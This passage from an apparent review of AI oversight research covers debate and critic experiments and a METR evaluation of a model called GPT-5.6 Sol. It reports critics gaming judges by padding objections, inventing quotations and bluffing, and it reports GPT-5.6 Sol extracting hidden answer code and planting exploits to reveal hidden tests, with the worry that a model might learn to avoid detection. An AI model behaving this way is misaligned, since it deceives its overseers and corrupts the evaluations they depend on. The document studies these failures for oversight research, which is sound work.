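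In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two. In one of those, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it had started summarizing the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic. In this setting, a single critique gave almost all of the benefit of several rounds of debate.

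These tests measured only the accuracy of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues trained models on such verdicts, using the same model as both solver and critic and rewarding the critic when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when an automatic answer checker provided the reward. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. As with Rubric Dropout, this helps most when developers can't tell when to stop training.

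People still benefit from debates between much newer models, but the gains look smaller when judges have no verified source to rely on. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people who were right and people who were wrong about each general topic.

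After a debate, the share of people who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. The gain from debate is statistically significant but may overstate how well debate works, because the debate group started below chance. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent.

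When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

In the same study, debate gave mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the fall could be due to chance. Panels of seven AI judges also discussed each debate. Panels of different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent during the discussion, while panels of copies of one model went from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the foundation example, since copies of one judge are likely to make the same mistakes.

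### When the helper misleads

An adviser that can persuade a judge of the truth may also persuade the judge of something false, which is a serious problem when the judge has only one adviser. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, because advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of oversight by human judges, describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers whether or not the advisers were right.

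Facing an opponent makes it harder to mislead a judge but doesn't prevent it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Tactics such as jargon and padding shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The study included only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

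Training can also teach the critic to game the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, critics wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50–150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Critics learned the same habits whether or not they were instructed to be honest.

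When the researchers weakened the judge, critics bluffed by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply undid some of the damage, even though both sides also learned to write in capitals and bold type. So a reply helped a judge who was easy to bluff, but it added little when Elasky and colleagues' judges checked claims for themselves.

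The objection is right that a helper's opinion shouldn't count as evidence in itself. A helper is most useful when it points the judge to something they can check, such as a verified quotation or an input that makes a program fail. The judge then doesn't need to trust the helper, only to do the check correctly. Checks can still fail, so for each round of checking, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) counts the risk that the check passes a false claim separately from the risk that the person carries it out incorrectly.

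Helpers may also overlook the same errors as the model they are checking. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments erred mostly by approving wrong answers, not by inventing faults. In several of these studies, the debaters were copies of one model, so they may share a mistaken belief that neither will challenge. Tools can offer a more independent check, since a model's beliefs about a program don't affect whether it crashes.

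### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had to decide how to interpret a time-horizon estimate distorted by cheating. It had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

METR detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Elsewhere, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended greatly on how METR scored these attempts.

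| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these methods is clearly right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure could underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success treats an exploit as programming skill. Leaving it out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, and METR had few of those to begin with. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

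METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Averaging them would have made no sense, because the differences came from exploits rather than ordinary noise. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

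This conclusion is reasonable but less certain than one based on a good measurement. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks might also cheat on other benchmarks. A long-term trend is also a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it.

METR also used judgment to interpret the misbehavior. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported openly bad behavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed much less of this behavior, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A metric that counted incidents would record the same drop as an improvement.

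METR had no evident reason to want a high score, but it wasn't fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

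### How much can experts check?

Careful judgment takes too much time to apply to everything. Code reviews in the CriticGPT study took a median of 50 minutes each. At that rate, a person would need about 32 years of full-time work to give the verdicts for one of Lyu and colleagues' small training runs. Even Khan and colleagues' experiments, which used short stories and no training on the human verdicts, took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time.

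Experts can therefore usually check only a sample, which works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a fault affects 2 percent of outputs, an expert must read about 149 randomly chosen outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At 50 minutes each, that takes about 124 hours. If the fault affects one output in a thousand, the expert must read nearly 3,000 outputs, which takes about 2,500 hours. An expert who recognizes the fault only half the time must read about twice as many outputs in either case.

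Developers can make better use of experts by choosing what to send them. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to find real problems if they started with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest. Developers can also accept the verdicts that ordinary judges are sure of and send the rest to experts. In Khan and colleagues' debates, verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence covered 65 percent of the questions, and 94 percent of those verdicts were correct. That would have left about a third of the questions for experts.

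Sorting by confidence saves less expert time on harder material. When Carro and colleagues kept only the most confident verdicts, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 75 percent, but those verdicts covered just 27.6 percent of cases. Experts would have had to judge the rest, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still have been wrong. Sorting also fails for the most convincing wrong answers, because judges who feel sure of them won't send them to an expert. A developer would also need experts to check a random sample of the confident verdicts, which leaves less time for the doubtful ones.
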